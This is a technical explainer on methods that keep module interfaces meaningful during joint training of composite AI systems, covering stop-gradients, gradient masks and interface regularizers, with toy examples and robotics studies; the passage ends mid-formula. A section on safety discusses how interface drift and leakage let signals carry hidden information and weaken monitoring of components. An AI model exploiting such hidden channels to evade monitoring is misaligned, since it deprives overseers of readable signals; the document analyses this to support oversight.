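# Training techniques that preserve module interfaces in composite AI systems

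## What a module interface is and how joint training changes it

A composite AI system consists of several trained parts that pass outputs to one another. In a voice assistant, for example, one part turns speech into text, another works out from the text which command the user means, and the assistant then sets a timer or plays a song. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses the same pairing of speech recognition and semantic interpretation to illustrate how AI developers ordinarily build broad systems out of narrower ones. Self-driving cars, robots and chatbots that search the web have a similar structure, with more parts.

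Each part is a module, or component, with its own inputs, outputs and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An interface is the signal one module passes to another, together with what that signal is supposed to mean. In the assistant, the interface is the transcript, a string of text that is supposed to contain the words the user spoke. A module's role is the job its designers specified for it, stated without reference to the whole system's final result. The transcriber's role is to write down what the user said, and it does not include setting the right timer, even though the transcript is used for that.

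Developers can train the two modules separately, the transcriber on recordings with correct transcripts and the interpreter on sentences with correct commands. In end-to-end, or joint, training, they instead update both modules together to improve one measure of the final output. Joint training often produces a better assistant, but it can also change what the transcript means. Suppose the interpreter processes "set a timer for ten minutes" well and "give me a shout in ten minutes" badly. Joint training can then lead the transcriber to write the first sentence when the user spoke the second. The transcript is still ordinary English text, but it no longer records what the user said. This is interface drift, a change during training in what an interface signal means while its format stays the same. A related fault is leakage, in which the signal carries information beyond its intended meaning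 and a later module uses that information. For example, the transcript would leak tone of voice if the transcriber learned to add a stray comma whenever the speaker sounded angry and the interpreter learned to respond to the comma.

Several training techniques guard against this. A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the training signal from flowing back, and a gradient mask lets only chosen data train a chosen module. Freezing a component keeps its parameters fixed while others train. Staged training trains the modules in a fixed order, with some of them frozen or shielded at each stage. Other techniques apply a training objective at the interface itself. A per-module loss or reward scores one module's own output, intermediate supervision scores that output against labels, and an interface regularizer adds a penalty when the signal moves away from its agreed form or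 meaning. Whether a system needs any of these techniques depends on how joint training would change its interfaces without them.

### How a training signal reaches a module

Training a neural network usually means reducing its loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong and zero when it is right. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

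For an upstream module this calculation runs through whatever lies downstream. Call the transcriber A, the interpreter B, the signal between them s and the final loss L. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for A's parameters θ_A is

∂L/∂θ_A = (∂L/∂s) · (∂s/∂θ_A).

The factor ∂L/∂s measures how the final loss would change if the signal changed a little, given the current B. If B mishandles some correct signals, this factor pushes A towards incorrect ones that B handles better.

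A transcript is made of discrete words, which can't be changed by small amounts, so ∂L/∂s does not exist. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this derivative. The system produces many outputs, each final result receives a reward, and training raises the probability of the outputs that preceded high rewards. In its simplest form, the update to A is the average of R · ∇ log p(s | x), where R is the reward and p(s | x) is the probability that A writes transcript s on hearing x. No term in that expression compares s with the words the user spoke.

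*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 methods for tuning such systems, most of them centred on large language models. Some methods use written criticism from another language model as the training signal. Others turn the system's score into rewards or into examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. One surveyed method, SiriuS, collects the intermediate outputs from runs whose final answers scored well and fine-tunes each module separately on its own part of them. Because SiriuS selects these examples by final score, the training is not purely local, and a false transcript that happened to produce the right timer would count as a good example.

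### What the joint objective leaves open

Write f_A and f_B for what the two modules compute, x for the input and y for the correct final output. Joint training solves

minimise over θ_A and θ_B: E[ ℓ( f_B( f_A(x; θ_A); θ_B ), y ) ],

where ℓ is the loss on one example and E is the average over the data. Lee and colleagues give the objective for compound systems in general, and it has the same form: maximise the average score of the system's final answer. The signal s = f_A(x) appears only on the way to that answer.

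If A applies any reversible recoding h to its output and B undoes h before doing its usual work, the system gives the same final output on every input. Its loss is therefore unchanged, but the signal between the modules may become unreadable. The joint objective constrains only the composition of f_A and f_B, so the signal can be recoded in any way that the modules are flexible enough to carry out. Which of these equivalent systems training produces depends on the initial parameters and details of the optimiser.

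### A two-module example

Suppose module A should output s = 2x for an input x, and module B should output 3s, so the target for the whole system is 6x. Each module has one parameter, so A outputs s = ax, B outputs bs, and the system outputs abx. If E[x²] = 1, the system's mean squared error is (ab − 6)². This error is zero whenever ab = 6, but both modules perform their intended roles only when a = 2 and b = 3.

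Gradient descent starts at a = b = 1. The gradient is 2b(ab − 6) for a and 2a(ab − 6) for b. These are equal when a = b, so the two parameters stay equal as they rise to √6, about 2.449. The system then outputs the correct 6x, but its interface carries 2.449x instead of 2x, an error of 22%. Replacing A with a correct module that outputs 2x lowers the system's output to 4.90x and raises its squared error from 0 to 1.21.

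Starting A at its correct value does not keep it there. With small steps, gradient descent on this loss keeps a² − b² constant. From a = 2 and b = 1, where A is correct and B is untrained, training ends near a = 2.77 and b = 2.16, and A's output is 39% off. This happens because the error caused by B being too small pushes a up as well as b. Adding a slight penalty on large parameters, as is common, would not restore the original meaning of A's output either, because among positive pairs whose product is 6, the penalty favours a = b = √6.

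Preserving the interface is free here. Hold a at 2, train B alone, and b rises to 3. The cost appears when B cannot adapt. Fix b at 2.5, as if B came from a supplier who allows no changes, and train A on the task error plus a penalty for leaving its role:

(2.5a − 6)² + λ(a − 2)².

The penalty is an interface regularizer and λ is its weight. The minimum lies at a = (15 + 2λ)/(6.25 + λ).

| λ | a | Interface error | Task error |
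|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.345 | 17% | 0.019 |
| 10 | 2.154 | 8% | 0.379 |
| infinity | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With b fixed at 2.5, the system outputs 6x only if A outputs 2.4x, so either A departs from its role or the result contains an error. If the penalty removes a fraction f of the drift, the task error is f² times what it would be if all the drift were removed. Removing a tenth of the drift therefore produces a hundredth of that error, and removing half produces a quarter. A developer who can accept an approximately correct interface may add very little task error, at least in a problem this simple.

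Preserving an interface reduces accuracy when no available setting of the other modules makes the agreed signal sufficient for the task. One possible cause is a rigid downstream module. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe other causes in systems whose models are trained separately. They define a self-defeating improvement as one where an upstream model gets better at its own task but a downstream model gets worse, even after the downstream models are retrained to match. In one example, the downstream model is a linear classifier, but the more accurate upstream signal requires a curved boundary. In another, the downstream model could use the better signal but has only six labelled examples to learn from. The agreed signal may also carry too little information. An upstream model that separates cats from dogs can improve by giving all dogs the same representation, which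 leaves a downstream model unable to tell breeds apart. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. They argue that learned models rarely behave like the interchangeable modules of ordinary software because they "lack an explicit specification of their functionality". There is also a theory of the general conditions under which separate training reduces accuracy.

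### Two scales for judging a technique

The first scale is the performance gap, which is the final-task score of a system trained with an interface-preserving technique minus the score of the same system trained end to end. The gap is negative when the technique lowers the score. In the example with b fixed at 2.5, a penalty of λ = 10 raises squared error by 0.379. When B is free to adapt, holding A to its role leaves a gap of zero.

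The second scale is how far a module keeps its role, which takes more than one measurement. The most direct is the accuracy of the intermediate output, such as how often the transcript matches what the user said. Leakage has to be measured separately, because a transcript can have every word right and still encode the speaker's mood in its commas. Researchers have measured leakage most closely in networks that must name human-readable concepts before they answer. The last measurement is the response to an intervention, in which someone replaces the signal by hand, for example with the correct value, and observes the rest of the system. If B treats the signal as having its agreed meaning, a corrected transcript should produce a better command.

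These measurements can give conflicting results. One common way to inspect a signal is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some quantity from the signal. In the two-module example, x can be recovered exactly from the drifted signal 2.449x, so a probe for x would not detect the drift. Comparing the signal with 2x would reveal it, as would swapping in a correct A.

### Whether modules specialise by themselves

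*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested whether a modular system trained on the final result will find a sensible division of labour without special care. The experiments used artificial data with a known correct division. Each example came with a marker that selected one of several rules. Given the numbers 1 and 2, for instance, the answer might be 3 under a rule of addition and 2 under a rule of multiplication. The systems had as many modules as rules, and the final output was a weighted sum of the modules' outputs.

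Mittal and colleagues compared four designs. The first was a single large network. In the second, each module set its own weight from the whole input. In the third, the weights depended only on the rule marker. In the fourth, they assigned one module to each rule by hand, so the system was perfectly specialised from the start. They trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules, several network types and sizes, and fresh data at every step.

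The hand-assigned systems performed best in most of the comparisons. The systems that had to learn the assignment beat the single network, but often only by a small margin, and they did not specialise well. Collapse scores measure the under-use of modules. One of them is 0 when the least-used module does its fair share of the work and 1 when it does none. Specialisation scores measure how far the learned assignment is from a one-to-one match between modules and rules. Both kinds of score got worse as the number of rules grew, and giving the system the rule marker directly helped only a little.

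These architectures could represent the perfectly specialised solution, just as a = 2, b = 3 lies on the curve ab = 6, but end-to-end training did not find it. Unlike in the two-module example, where the drifted solution performs as well as the correct one, poor specialisation here also lowered the final score, especially with many rules. Systems with imposed roles performed better, but this advantage disappeared with few rules, and the single network sometimes did better.

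Mittal and colleagues' modules work in parallel and do not pass signals along a chain, so their result is more about the division of labour than the meaning of an interface. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) let the modules communicate. Each of two 25-neuron recurrent networks saw one handwritten digit. The system had to report one of the digits, depending on whether the two had the same parity, so each network could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction of possible connections between the networks. They measured specialisation by probing each network for each digit, disabling one network, and correlating internal activity while one digit stayed fixed.

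All three measures showed only weak specialisation until the connections became extremely sparse. On the standard index of structural modularity, which cannot exceed 0.5 for two modules, even networks above 0.4 were weakly specialised. By the paper's formula, an index of 0.4 corresponds to about 11% of the possible connections, or roughly 69 in each direction for a task that needs one bit. More connections raised test accuracy, as expected from the extra parameters, and lowered specialisation. Specialisation was strongest when neurons or connections were scarce and when the two digits were statistically independent. With wide communication, it dropped during a single run as soon as the networks began to exchange signals. These are toy networks, but the task was very well suited to specialisation.

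Adding terms to the training loss can change how much parts of a network specialize. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of an image classifier into four blocks of neurons and let only the most active block respond to each image. Two extra loss terms favoured a clear winner for each image and even use of the blocks across images. They measured the mutual information between an image's class and its block, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. On a 100-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection, it rose from 0.036 in the ordinary network to 0.649, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four blocks. Accuracy was 57.84%, compared with 58.77% for the ordinary network. On a larger network, ResNet-18, the method raised accuracy by about three quarters of a point.

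Their intervention test gave more mixed results. They switched off each block in turn and compared the damage to the classes that mostly used it with the damage to all others. In the layer behind the main result, the difference was almost the same with their method (10.99 percentage points) as in the ordinary network (10.58), even though mutual information rose eighteenfold. One layer later, the difference was 18 points with their method and about 7 in the ordinary network. Which block responds to an image can therefore become far more informative while the network's dependence on that block barely changes. The blocks also had no roles assigned in advance. Some came to specialise in dogs or vehicles, but this kind of specialisation doesn't ensure that a designer gets a module for a particular job, such as transcription.

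In large language models the question is still in dispute. Many of them use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts act as fine-grained specialists, some joining word fragments and others enforcing the format of the output. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) reports that most experts in an image classifier specialise in one or two classes when training includes a term for balanced use. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the neurons inside the experts of six language models. The neurons most important for a subject such as medicine or code were fairly stable, with 58–74% overlap between samples of the same subject and 15–24% across subjects. Between 13% and 23% of experts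 held most of the neurons specific to a given subject. Those experts also served other subjects, so the specialisation is real but does not follow the boundaries between experts.

### Why narrow roles matter to safety

Drexler argues for obtaining broad AI capability from many services with bounded tasks rather than from one general agent with open-ended goals. In his example, a translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, however capable it becomes. He accepts that the inside of a trained network may stay opaque, but people can still choose what information and training objective each component gets, and monitor what passes between components. For example, a system that organises food production would ordinarily call on services that prepare and deliver food, so a request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning. Drexler also warns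 that end-to-end training might make it impossible to identify the components' functions, separate them, or train and test them intensively.

Interface drift weakens some of these controls more than others. A component cannot pass on information it never had, however the signal is encoded. Monitoring is more fragile, because a person can learn what the assistant heard from the transcript only while the transcript means what it should. Drexler expects cost pressure to strip components of abilities irrelevant to their tasks, but he allows that a component trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, as long as these are not both costly and irrelevant to the external objective. Leakage that improves the final score meets that condition because it is relevant to the objective. The cost argument is also weaker now where every module is a general-purpose language model. In SiriuS,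 for instance, modules with roles such as "Physicist" and "Mathematician" are language models whose roles depend on instructions and training, and they have other abilities beyond those roles.

Drexler does not claim that bounded services guarantee safety. Developers could combine them into the kind of unitary agent he hopes to avoid, their interactions could produce harmful agent-like behaviour, and points of control do not prevent accidents or abuse by themselves.

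## Stop-gradient boundaries between modules

A stop-gradient, usually written sg(x), counts as a constant when the training software computes gradients:

sg(x) = x, with d sg(x)/dx = 0.

A stop-gradient operation returns its input unchanged but deliberately sets the derivative to 0 instead of its true value of 1. Common libraries for training neural networks provide it as a single command. Adding it doesn't affect the system's current output, only which parameters learn from which loss.

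Take modules A and B again, this time with a continuous signal s between them. A has its own loss, L_A, which compares s with what s should be. The final loss, L_B, now depends on f_B(sg(s)) instead of f_B(s), so the chain rule for A's parameters picks up a factor of zero:

∂L_B/∂θ_A = (∂L_B/∂sg(s)) · 0 · (∂s/∂θ_A) = 0.

L_B therefore trains only B. L_A trains only A, because s does not depend on B's parameters.

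In the earlier numerical example, where the system outputs abx and the correct values are a = 2 and b = 3, a stop-gradient on A's output keeps a correct A at 2. If training starts from a = b = 1 with no loss on A, however, a stays at 1 and b rises to 6. The final output is then correct, but A's output is half its correct value. Because the stop-gradient prevents the final loss from changing A's output, the meaning of that output has to come from earlier training or from a separate loss on A. If A starts out correct and B cannot adapt, the stop-gradient reduces accuracy as much as an infinitely heavy interface penalty would.

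Unlike freezing module A, a stop-gradient still lets other losses change A's parameters. It applies equally to every training example, whereas a gradient mask can depend on which dataset an example came from. When A writes discrete text and learns by reinforcement from the final result, there is no gradient through the text to block, so developers have to change A's reward to protect the transcript.

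### Goals that keep their meaning in FeUdal Networks

In 1993, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning, in which managers set subgoals and workers learn to achieve them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, presents FeUdal Networks as the extension of this idea to deep learning. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) tests an agent made of two modules, a Manager and a Worker, on Atari games and in a 3D environment. The Manager forms an internal description, s_t, of the game's state and outputs a goal, g_t, a direction in the space of those descriptions. The Worker receives the goal and picks an action at every step.

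The whole agent is differentiable, so the Manager's goals could be trained with gradients from the Worker's actions. "FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" rejects this option because it would "deprive Manager's goals g of any semantic meaning". This is the recoding problem from the previous section, since training could turn g_t into an arbitrary code.

Instead they let no gradient pass from the Worker to the Manager and gave the Manager an update of its own:

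∇g_t = A_t · ∇_θ cos( s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ) ).

Here c is a horizon of ten steps, cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and A_t is the reward the agent went on to collect minus the reward the Manager predicted. The update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved if A_t is positive, and away from it if A_t is negative. The Worker receives an extra reward equal to the average cosine between its recent movements and the goals set when those movements began. Both modules are therefore trained to treat g_t as a direction to move in over the next ten steps.

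The Manager's update also blocks gradients through s_t and s_{t+c}, treating them as constants even though they depend on the Manager's parameters θ. Otherwise, the Manager could raise the cosine by changing how it represents states so that whatever change had just occurred aligned with the goal it had set.

Vezhnevets and colleagues checked the goals in two ways. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards, the states that best matched the Manager's goals were recognisable waypoints in the first room. In *Seaquest*, they intervened on the interface by giving the Worker one random goal and holding it constant, and different goals kept the player's ship in different parts of the screen. Their ablation found that the Manager's separate update and the use of directions instead of absolute positions were both crucial for the best performance. The separation therefore raised the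 score as well as keeping the goals readable. The agent also beat a conventional recurrent network of about the same size on tasks that needed memory or long-term planning, but that comparison changes the whole architecture, so it does not isolate the effect of the gradient block.

They also point out that when related two-level agents learn end to end, either one low-level skill tends to take over the whole task or the upper level tends to switch skills at every step. Researchers usually add penalties to prevent this.

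Vezhnevets and colleagues still train the Worker on a weighted sum of the game's reward and a reward for following goals, whereas Dayan and Hinton wanted to hide the game's reward from the lower level completely. This gives the Worker some incentive to depart from its goal when doing so earns points. The Worker's behaviour also affects the Manager's update, which uses the reward and state changes that behaviour produces.

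### Knowledge insulation in robot models

Most of the recent evidence comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model is a robot controller that joins a network pretrained on images and text from the web (the backbone) to a smaller network that outputs movements (the action expert). Developers use the backbone because it can already connect words to objects that no robot has handled in training. The action expert usually starts from random parameters, so its early gradients carry little information about what the backbone should represent. If those gradients flow into the backbone, they can damage what it learned in pretraining.

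*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) studied this damage and proposed a stop-gradient as part of the fix. In one of its examples, a robot running the older model π0 was told to clear away a spoon but picked up a piece of trash. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists knowledge insulation as a refinement that applies across the different ways of producing actions.

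The interface here is much less clearly defined than a transcript, because the expert reads internal activations at every layer of the backbone and nobody has specified what each number means. But the backbone does have a role, which is to understand images and instructions. Researchers test whether it has kept that role by checking whether the robot follows instructions (language following) or by asking the backbone questions about pictures.

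The expert learns by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded sequence of movements a with random noise ω to get a^τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 and 1. The expert learns to predict ω − a from this mixture. At run time, it starts from pure noise and uses its predictions to produce a smooth movement in a few steps.

The two modules meet only in the attention layers. In such a layer each token (a piece of text, a patch of an image or a step of a movement) has a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of the others to get a set of weights, and then adds up the values with those weights. Write b for backbone tokens and a for the expert's tokens. Driess and colleagues compute the expert's side as

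[P_ab, P_aa] = softmax( [ Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ ] + mask ),

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a,

and the backbone's side as E_b = P_bb V_b. P_ab holds the weights that the expert's tokens place on backbone tokens. The formula needs two stop-gradients because the expert's loss could reach the backbone by two routes: through the keys, which affect where the expert looks, and through the values, which determine what it reads there. The line for E_b contains nothing from the expert, so information passes forward from the backbone to the expert and never the other way.

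With both routes closed, the flow-matching loss trains only the expert. The backbone learns from a different loss. A tokenizer called FAST compresses each recorded movement into a short string of discrete tokens, and the backbone learns to predict these tokens one after another, as it would predict words. It also continues to train on image captions, questions about pictures and similar data. The robot never uses the action tokens at run time; their purpose is to make the backbone represent what a controller needs. Because the two losses train separate parameters, there is no trade-off to tune between them, and the total loss weights them equally.

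Driess and colleagues call stopping the gradient sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), the company's own account of the work, explains that a backbone that gets no gradient from robot data does not adapt to controlling a robot. In the extreme case, with a frozen backbone, the robot scored 0% on folding shirts.

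#### What the block contributed

Comparing the full method with joint training, which uses the same losses but lets the expert's gradient through, isolates the effect of the block. When the task was to put three items into a kitchen drawer in a room that was not in the training data, joint training followed instructions worse than the full method. So did π0, which has the expert's loss and no action tokens. However, when the backbone also trained on image-text data, joint training followed language well on several other tests, including clearing a table. For objects that were new to the robot, Physical Intelligence found that image-text data improved generalisation the most, and that the block helped significantly when there was no such data. The benefits of the two measures therefore overlap, and a developer who already mixes in plenty of image-text data should expect less from the block.

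The statistical support for the block alone is modest. Each policy had ten trials per task. The full method's advantage over joint training had a p-value of 0.049 on the drawer task and 0.083 on shirt folding.

The gain in training speed is much larger, but it probably comes mostly from the action tokens rather than the stop-gradient. On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. The insulated model learned about as fast as π0-FAST, an earlier model that outputs only action tokens and has no expert to insulate against. The action tokens add about 20% to training computation, but the reduction in steps more than offsets this. The expert makes the robot faster at run time, and π0-FAST took twice as long to clear the table.

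Language following remained "far from perfect" by the team's account, probably because the training data contains correlations that let a model guess the task from the image alone. A stop-gradient can't keep the model from learning these correlations, because the backbone also learns them from its own losses.

Other developers have adopted the design. For robots that carry out laboratory procedures, *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a backbone on action tokens and then attaches an expert behind a stop-gradient. Another remedy is to pretrain the expert before connecting it, so that its first gradients do not come from random weights.

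### A conflicting result from Wall-OSS-0.5

A year after the knowledge-insulation work, a team at X Square Robot ran nearly the same comparison and got the opposite result. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot model with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, an action expert that attends to it, and both kinds of action loss. The team trained four versions from the same pretrained backbone for 70,000 steps each and scored them by how much of each of five real-robot tasks they completed. All four backbones were also trained on image-text data.

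| Training | Action-token loss trains backbone | Flow loss trains backbone | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full co-training | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Stop-gradient, then co-training | Yes | Second phase only | 49.6% |
| Flow only | No | Yes | 36.6% |
| Stop-gradient | Yes | No | 31.9% |

The stop-gradient version had a performance gap of −25.1 points and did worst on all five tasks. Its expert learned more slowly and ended with a higher flow loss, so the expert was underfitting. On questions about images, it scored slightly higher than the other three versions, but all four scores were about the same.

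The team's stop-gradient version met the condition set by Driess and colleagues because it kept the backbone's action-token loss. The conflict might come from several other differences between the studies, but neither team tested these in combination with the stop-gradient.

One factor is how much the expert's gradient would harm the backbone if it weren't blocked. The X Square team computes the flow loss on the predicted movement itself, and this loss is about a hundred times smaller than the token losses. After early training, it supplied only about 5% of the backbone's update. This small share and the near-identical image-question scores suggest that the expert's gradient was doing the backbone little damage. The image-text data probably helped too, as it did for Driess and colleagues. If the damage was small, blocking the gradient had little benefit and could mainly do harm.

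That does not explain why the harm was so large. The tokenizer is a plausible cause. FAST compresses movements by a fixed rule, whereas the X Square team trained its own tokenizer, whose decoder receives the robot's state when it turns tokens back into movements. Such tokens can leave out detail that the decoder can fill in from the state. A backbone that learns only from these tokens may then represent movements too coarsely for the expert, and the flow gradient would supply the missing detail. This is a conjecture. With full co-training, the new tokenizer reached 48.1% on four tasks, against 29.3% for FAST, but the team did not repeat that comparison with the gradient blocked.

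The loss weights are probably not the cause, although the Wall-OSS objective multiplies both token losses by 0.01 while Driess and colleagues weight their losses equally. Wall-OSS trains most of its parameters with the Muon optimiser, which makes updates of the same size whatever the size of the gradient. In the stop-gradient version, only gradients from the token losses reach the backbone, so scaling both losses down should barely change what it learns. Muon could still matter, because it evens out the strength of an update across directions. A small flow gradient may therefore have more influence than its size suggests in directions that the token losses don't affect.

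The blocked version was also learning more slowly, and 70,000 steps may have been too few when starting from a backbone with no robot experience. The two-phase version, which had the block only early in training, recovered 17.7 of the 25.1 points. This narrows down the cause a little. Most of the damage must have been reversible, and it cannot have come mainly from missing the expert's gradients at the very start.

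In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) ran a third test on real robots. They trained a two-armed robot with and without knowledge insulation, and with and without practice at naming the next subtask in words. Each version had 150 trials over six tasks.

| | With the block | Without the block |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask training | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| No subtask training | 26.0% | 17.3% |

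Success rates are higher with the block in both rows. Each rate has a standard error of three to four points, so even the larger difference, 8.7 points, is a little under two standard errors of the difference. The results are consistent with a modest benefit, or possibly none, but not with a loss near 25 points. Choghari and colleagues used FAST tokens and started from π0.5, which had already learned to control robots, so its backbone presumably already represented movements well when they inserted the block. The Wall-OSS backbone had to learn to do this with the block in place, in 70,000 steps.

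The three studies together don't establish a single cause, but they agree that blocking the gradient does little harm when the backbone's own loss already teaches it what the expert needs, and a lot of harm when it doesn't.

### Blocking the loss of an added module

A stop-gradient can also protect a backbone from an extra module while the main loss still trains everything. *Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module, or head, that predicts where the robot's gripper will next touch something, a region called an affordance. Its training labels are generated automatically by replaying simulated demonstrations and recording the contacts. The head outputs a heatmap over each camera image, with a peak on the handle of a mug, for instance.

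The head reads several layers of the backbone through stop-gradients, so the heatmap loss trains only the head. The action loss still trains both the backbone and the action expert. To influence the robot, the head sends a signal r to the expert through a learned matrix W, called the bridge. In the best version the bridge adds this signal to the visual information v that the expert already receives:

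v′ = v + W r.

An and colleagues started W either at zero, the usual cautious choice, or at random values. They tested the results on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four groups. The table gives results for the "Goal" tasks, which depend most on understanding the instruction, and the "Long" tasks, which have several stages, along with the average over all four groups.

| Version | Goal | Long | Average |
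|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 90.6% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| Head, gradient let through | 62.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Head, gradient blocked, W starts at zero | 93.4% | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| Head, gradient blocked, W starts at random | 96.2% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

When the heatmap head's gradient reached the backbone, the robot performed worse than it did without the head. Nearly all of the drop was on the Goal tasks, and the same version scored 100% on tasks that vary the object. This is what one would expect if the extra loss had weakened the backbone's ability to interpret instructions but not its other skills. When the gradient was blocked, the head did not hurt performance, and most of the gain over the original model came from initializing the bridge randomly.

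The 10.7-point difference between 85.5% and 96.2% is tentative because the 85.5% comes from a preliminary configuration, each version was trained only once, and everything was done in simulation. In other preliminary runs, letting the gradient through cut Goal success from 94% to below 32%, so the direction of the effect is consistent but its size varies a lot.

For anyone who wants to inspect the system, the choice of r matters more than the scores. The head passes r, a hidden feature from an intermediate stage, to the expert instead of its heatmap. An and colleagues chose this feature because the heatmap discards information about what the object is and why it matters. A person can look at the heatmap, but the expert acts on r, which could carry information missing from even an accurate heatmap. The stop-gradients that An and colleagues describe sit between the head and the backbone, and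 nothing in their design prevents the action loss from reshaping r to suit the expert.

An and colleagues also tested a readable interface by giving one version of the model the correct heatmap as an extra input image in both training and testing. This version scored 88.3%, compared with 94.0% for a matched model without the heatmap, and lost 19 points on the Long tasks. They suggest that the supplied answer became a shortcut that competed with the instruction. A downstream module may therefore use a readable interface poorly even when the values it carries are correct.

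### Correcting the gradient instead of blocking it

A full block discards the useful part of the downstream gradient along with the harmful part. Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, tries to remove only the harmful part. Before robot training starts, his method runs the backbone on 3,000 questions about images and records the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the activations in each layer. During training it measures how far the current values have moved:

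D = (1/d) · ( ‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖σ − σ₀‖² ),

where d is the number of activations in the layer. This is a standard distance between two bell-shaped distributions, apart from the division by d.

Each training step then computes two gradients for every layer. One, g_task, comes from the action expert's flow loss. The other, g_anchor, comes from the sum of the distances D. If their inner product is zero or positive, the task update does not push the layer away from its recorded statistics, and the method leaves it alone. If the inner product is negative, the method subtracts the conflicting component:

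g = g_task − ( ⟨g_task, g_anchor⟩ / ‖g_anchor‖² ) · g_anchor.

Suppose a layer had two parameters, with g_task = (3, −1) and g_anchor = (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The first parameter's update is unchanged, and the second parameter no longer moves in the direction that would increase D. The correction removes a fraction cos²θ of the gradient's squared length, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, which is 10% in this example. In Singh's experiment, about half the layers had a conflict at any step, but the correction removed only 0.62% on average.

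Singh trained a 3-billion-parameter backbone on LIBERO for 1,500 steps and then tested it on 5,000 questions about images that require outside knowledge.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before robot training | 60.15% |
| No protection | 57.36% |
| Small add-on matrices only (LoRA) | 59.32% |
| Stop-gradient with FAST tokens | 59.61% |
| AEGIS | 60.23% |

AEGIS kept the backbone at its original level, and its flow loss fell about as fast as with no protection. The stop-gradient version ended with a higher flow loss, as in Wall-OSS. Singh attributes this to the backbone being unable to adapt to the physical task. But that backbone was learning from action tokens at a quarter of the learning rate used for the others, which may partly explain the higher loss.

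The stop-gradient row also shows that a stop-gradient does not prevent drift caused by the protected module's own objective. The backbone lost about half a point even though no gradient from the expert reached it, so its own action-token loss must have caused the change. The X Square team saw something similar in pilot runs, where a strong action-token loss could substantially lower scores on image questions unless they added enough suitable image-text data.

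AEGIS adds about 40% to training time because each step needs a second backward pass. It also relies on means and standard deviations, which describe only coarsely what a layer represents. If two neurons with the same mean and spread exchanged functions, D would stay the same, but any module reading them would get the wrong signal. Singh did not measure how often the trained policies complete a task, in simulation or on a robot, so the evidence so far shows only that the method protects the backbone's answers without slowing the fall in action loss over a short run.

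### What still passes forward

The methods in this section control what a module learns but don't limit what its output contains. If the voice assistant's transcriber already adds stray commas when a speaker sounds angry, a stop-gradient keeps the interpreter's loss from reinforcing that pattern, but the interpreter can still learn to respond to the commas. Information about the speaker's tone then leaks through the transcript, even though no training pressure created the leak.

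A downstream module's reliance on such quirks shows up when someone replaces the upstream module. In the numerical example, the stop-gradient left a stuck at 1, so B learned b = 6 and the system gave the right answer, 6x. Replacing A with a correct module, where a = 2, changes the output to 12x and raises the squared error from 0 to 36.

An and colleagues measured the expert's reliance on the head directly by setting the head's signal r to zero at run time. With a bridge initialized at zero, this made almost no difference, and in one version Goal success went from 94.8% to 95.6%. The expert had not learned to depend on the head, and the head's small benefit came from its effect on training. In preliminary experiments with a randomly initialized bridge, the same test cut Goal success by 28 points. Such dependence is not a fault in itself, but because r is a hidden feature, the test does not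 reveal what information in r the expert relies on.

A stop-gradient does not block the forward path. During training, the correct action tokens sit in the same sequence as the movements that the expert is learning to produce, so the expert could learn to copy the answer from tokens that are absent at run time. Driess and colleagues prevented this by setting the attention mask so that the two kinds of action token could not attend to each other.

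## Gradient masks that choose which data may train which module

A gradient mask, unlike a stop-gradient, can differ from one training example to the next. Suppose the voice assistant's developers have a few recordings with checked transcripts and many more labeled only with the correct command. A mask could let all the recordings train the interpreter but only those with checked transcripts train the transcriber.

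Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, give the general method. Training software represents a network's calculation as a graph, with an edge from each value to every value computed directly from it. Gradients travel backwards along these edges. In gradient routing, each training example has its own weight α for each edge, and the gradient that reaches a value v is

g(v) = Σ_w α_vw · g(w) · ∂w/∂v,

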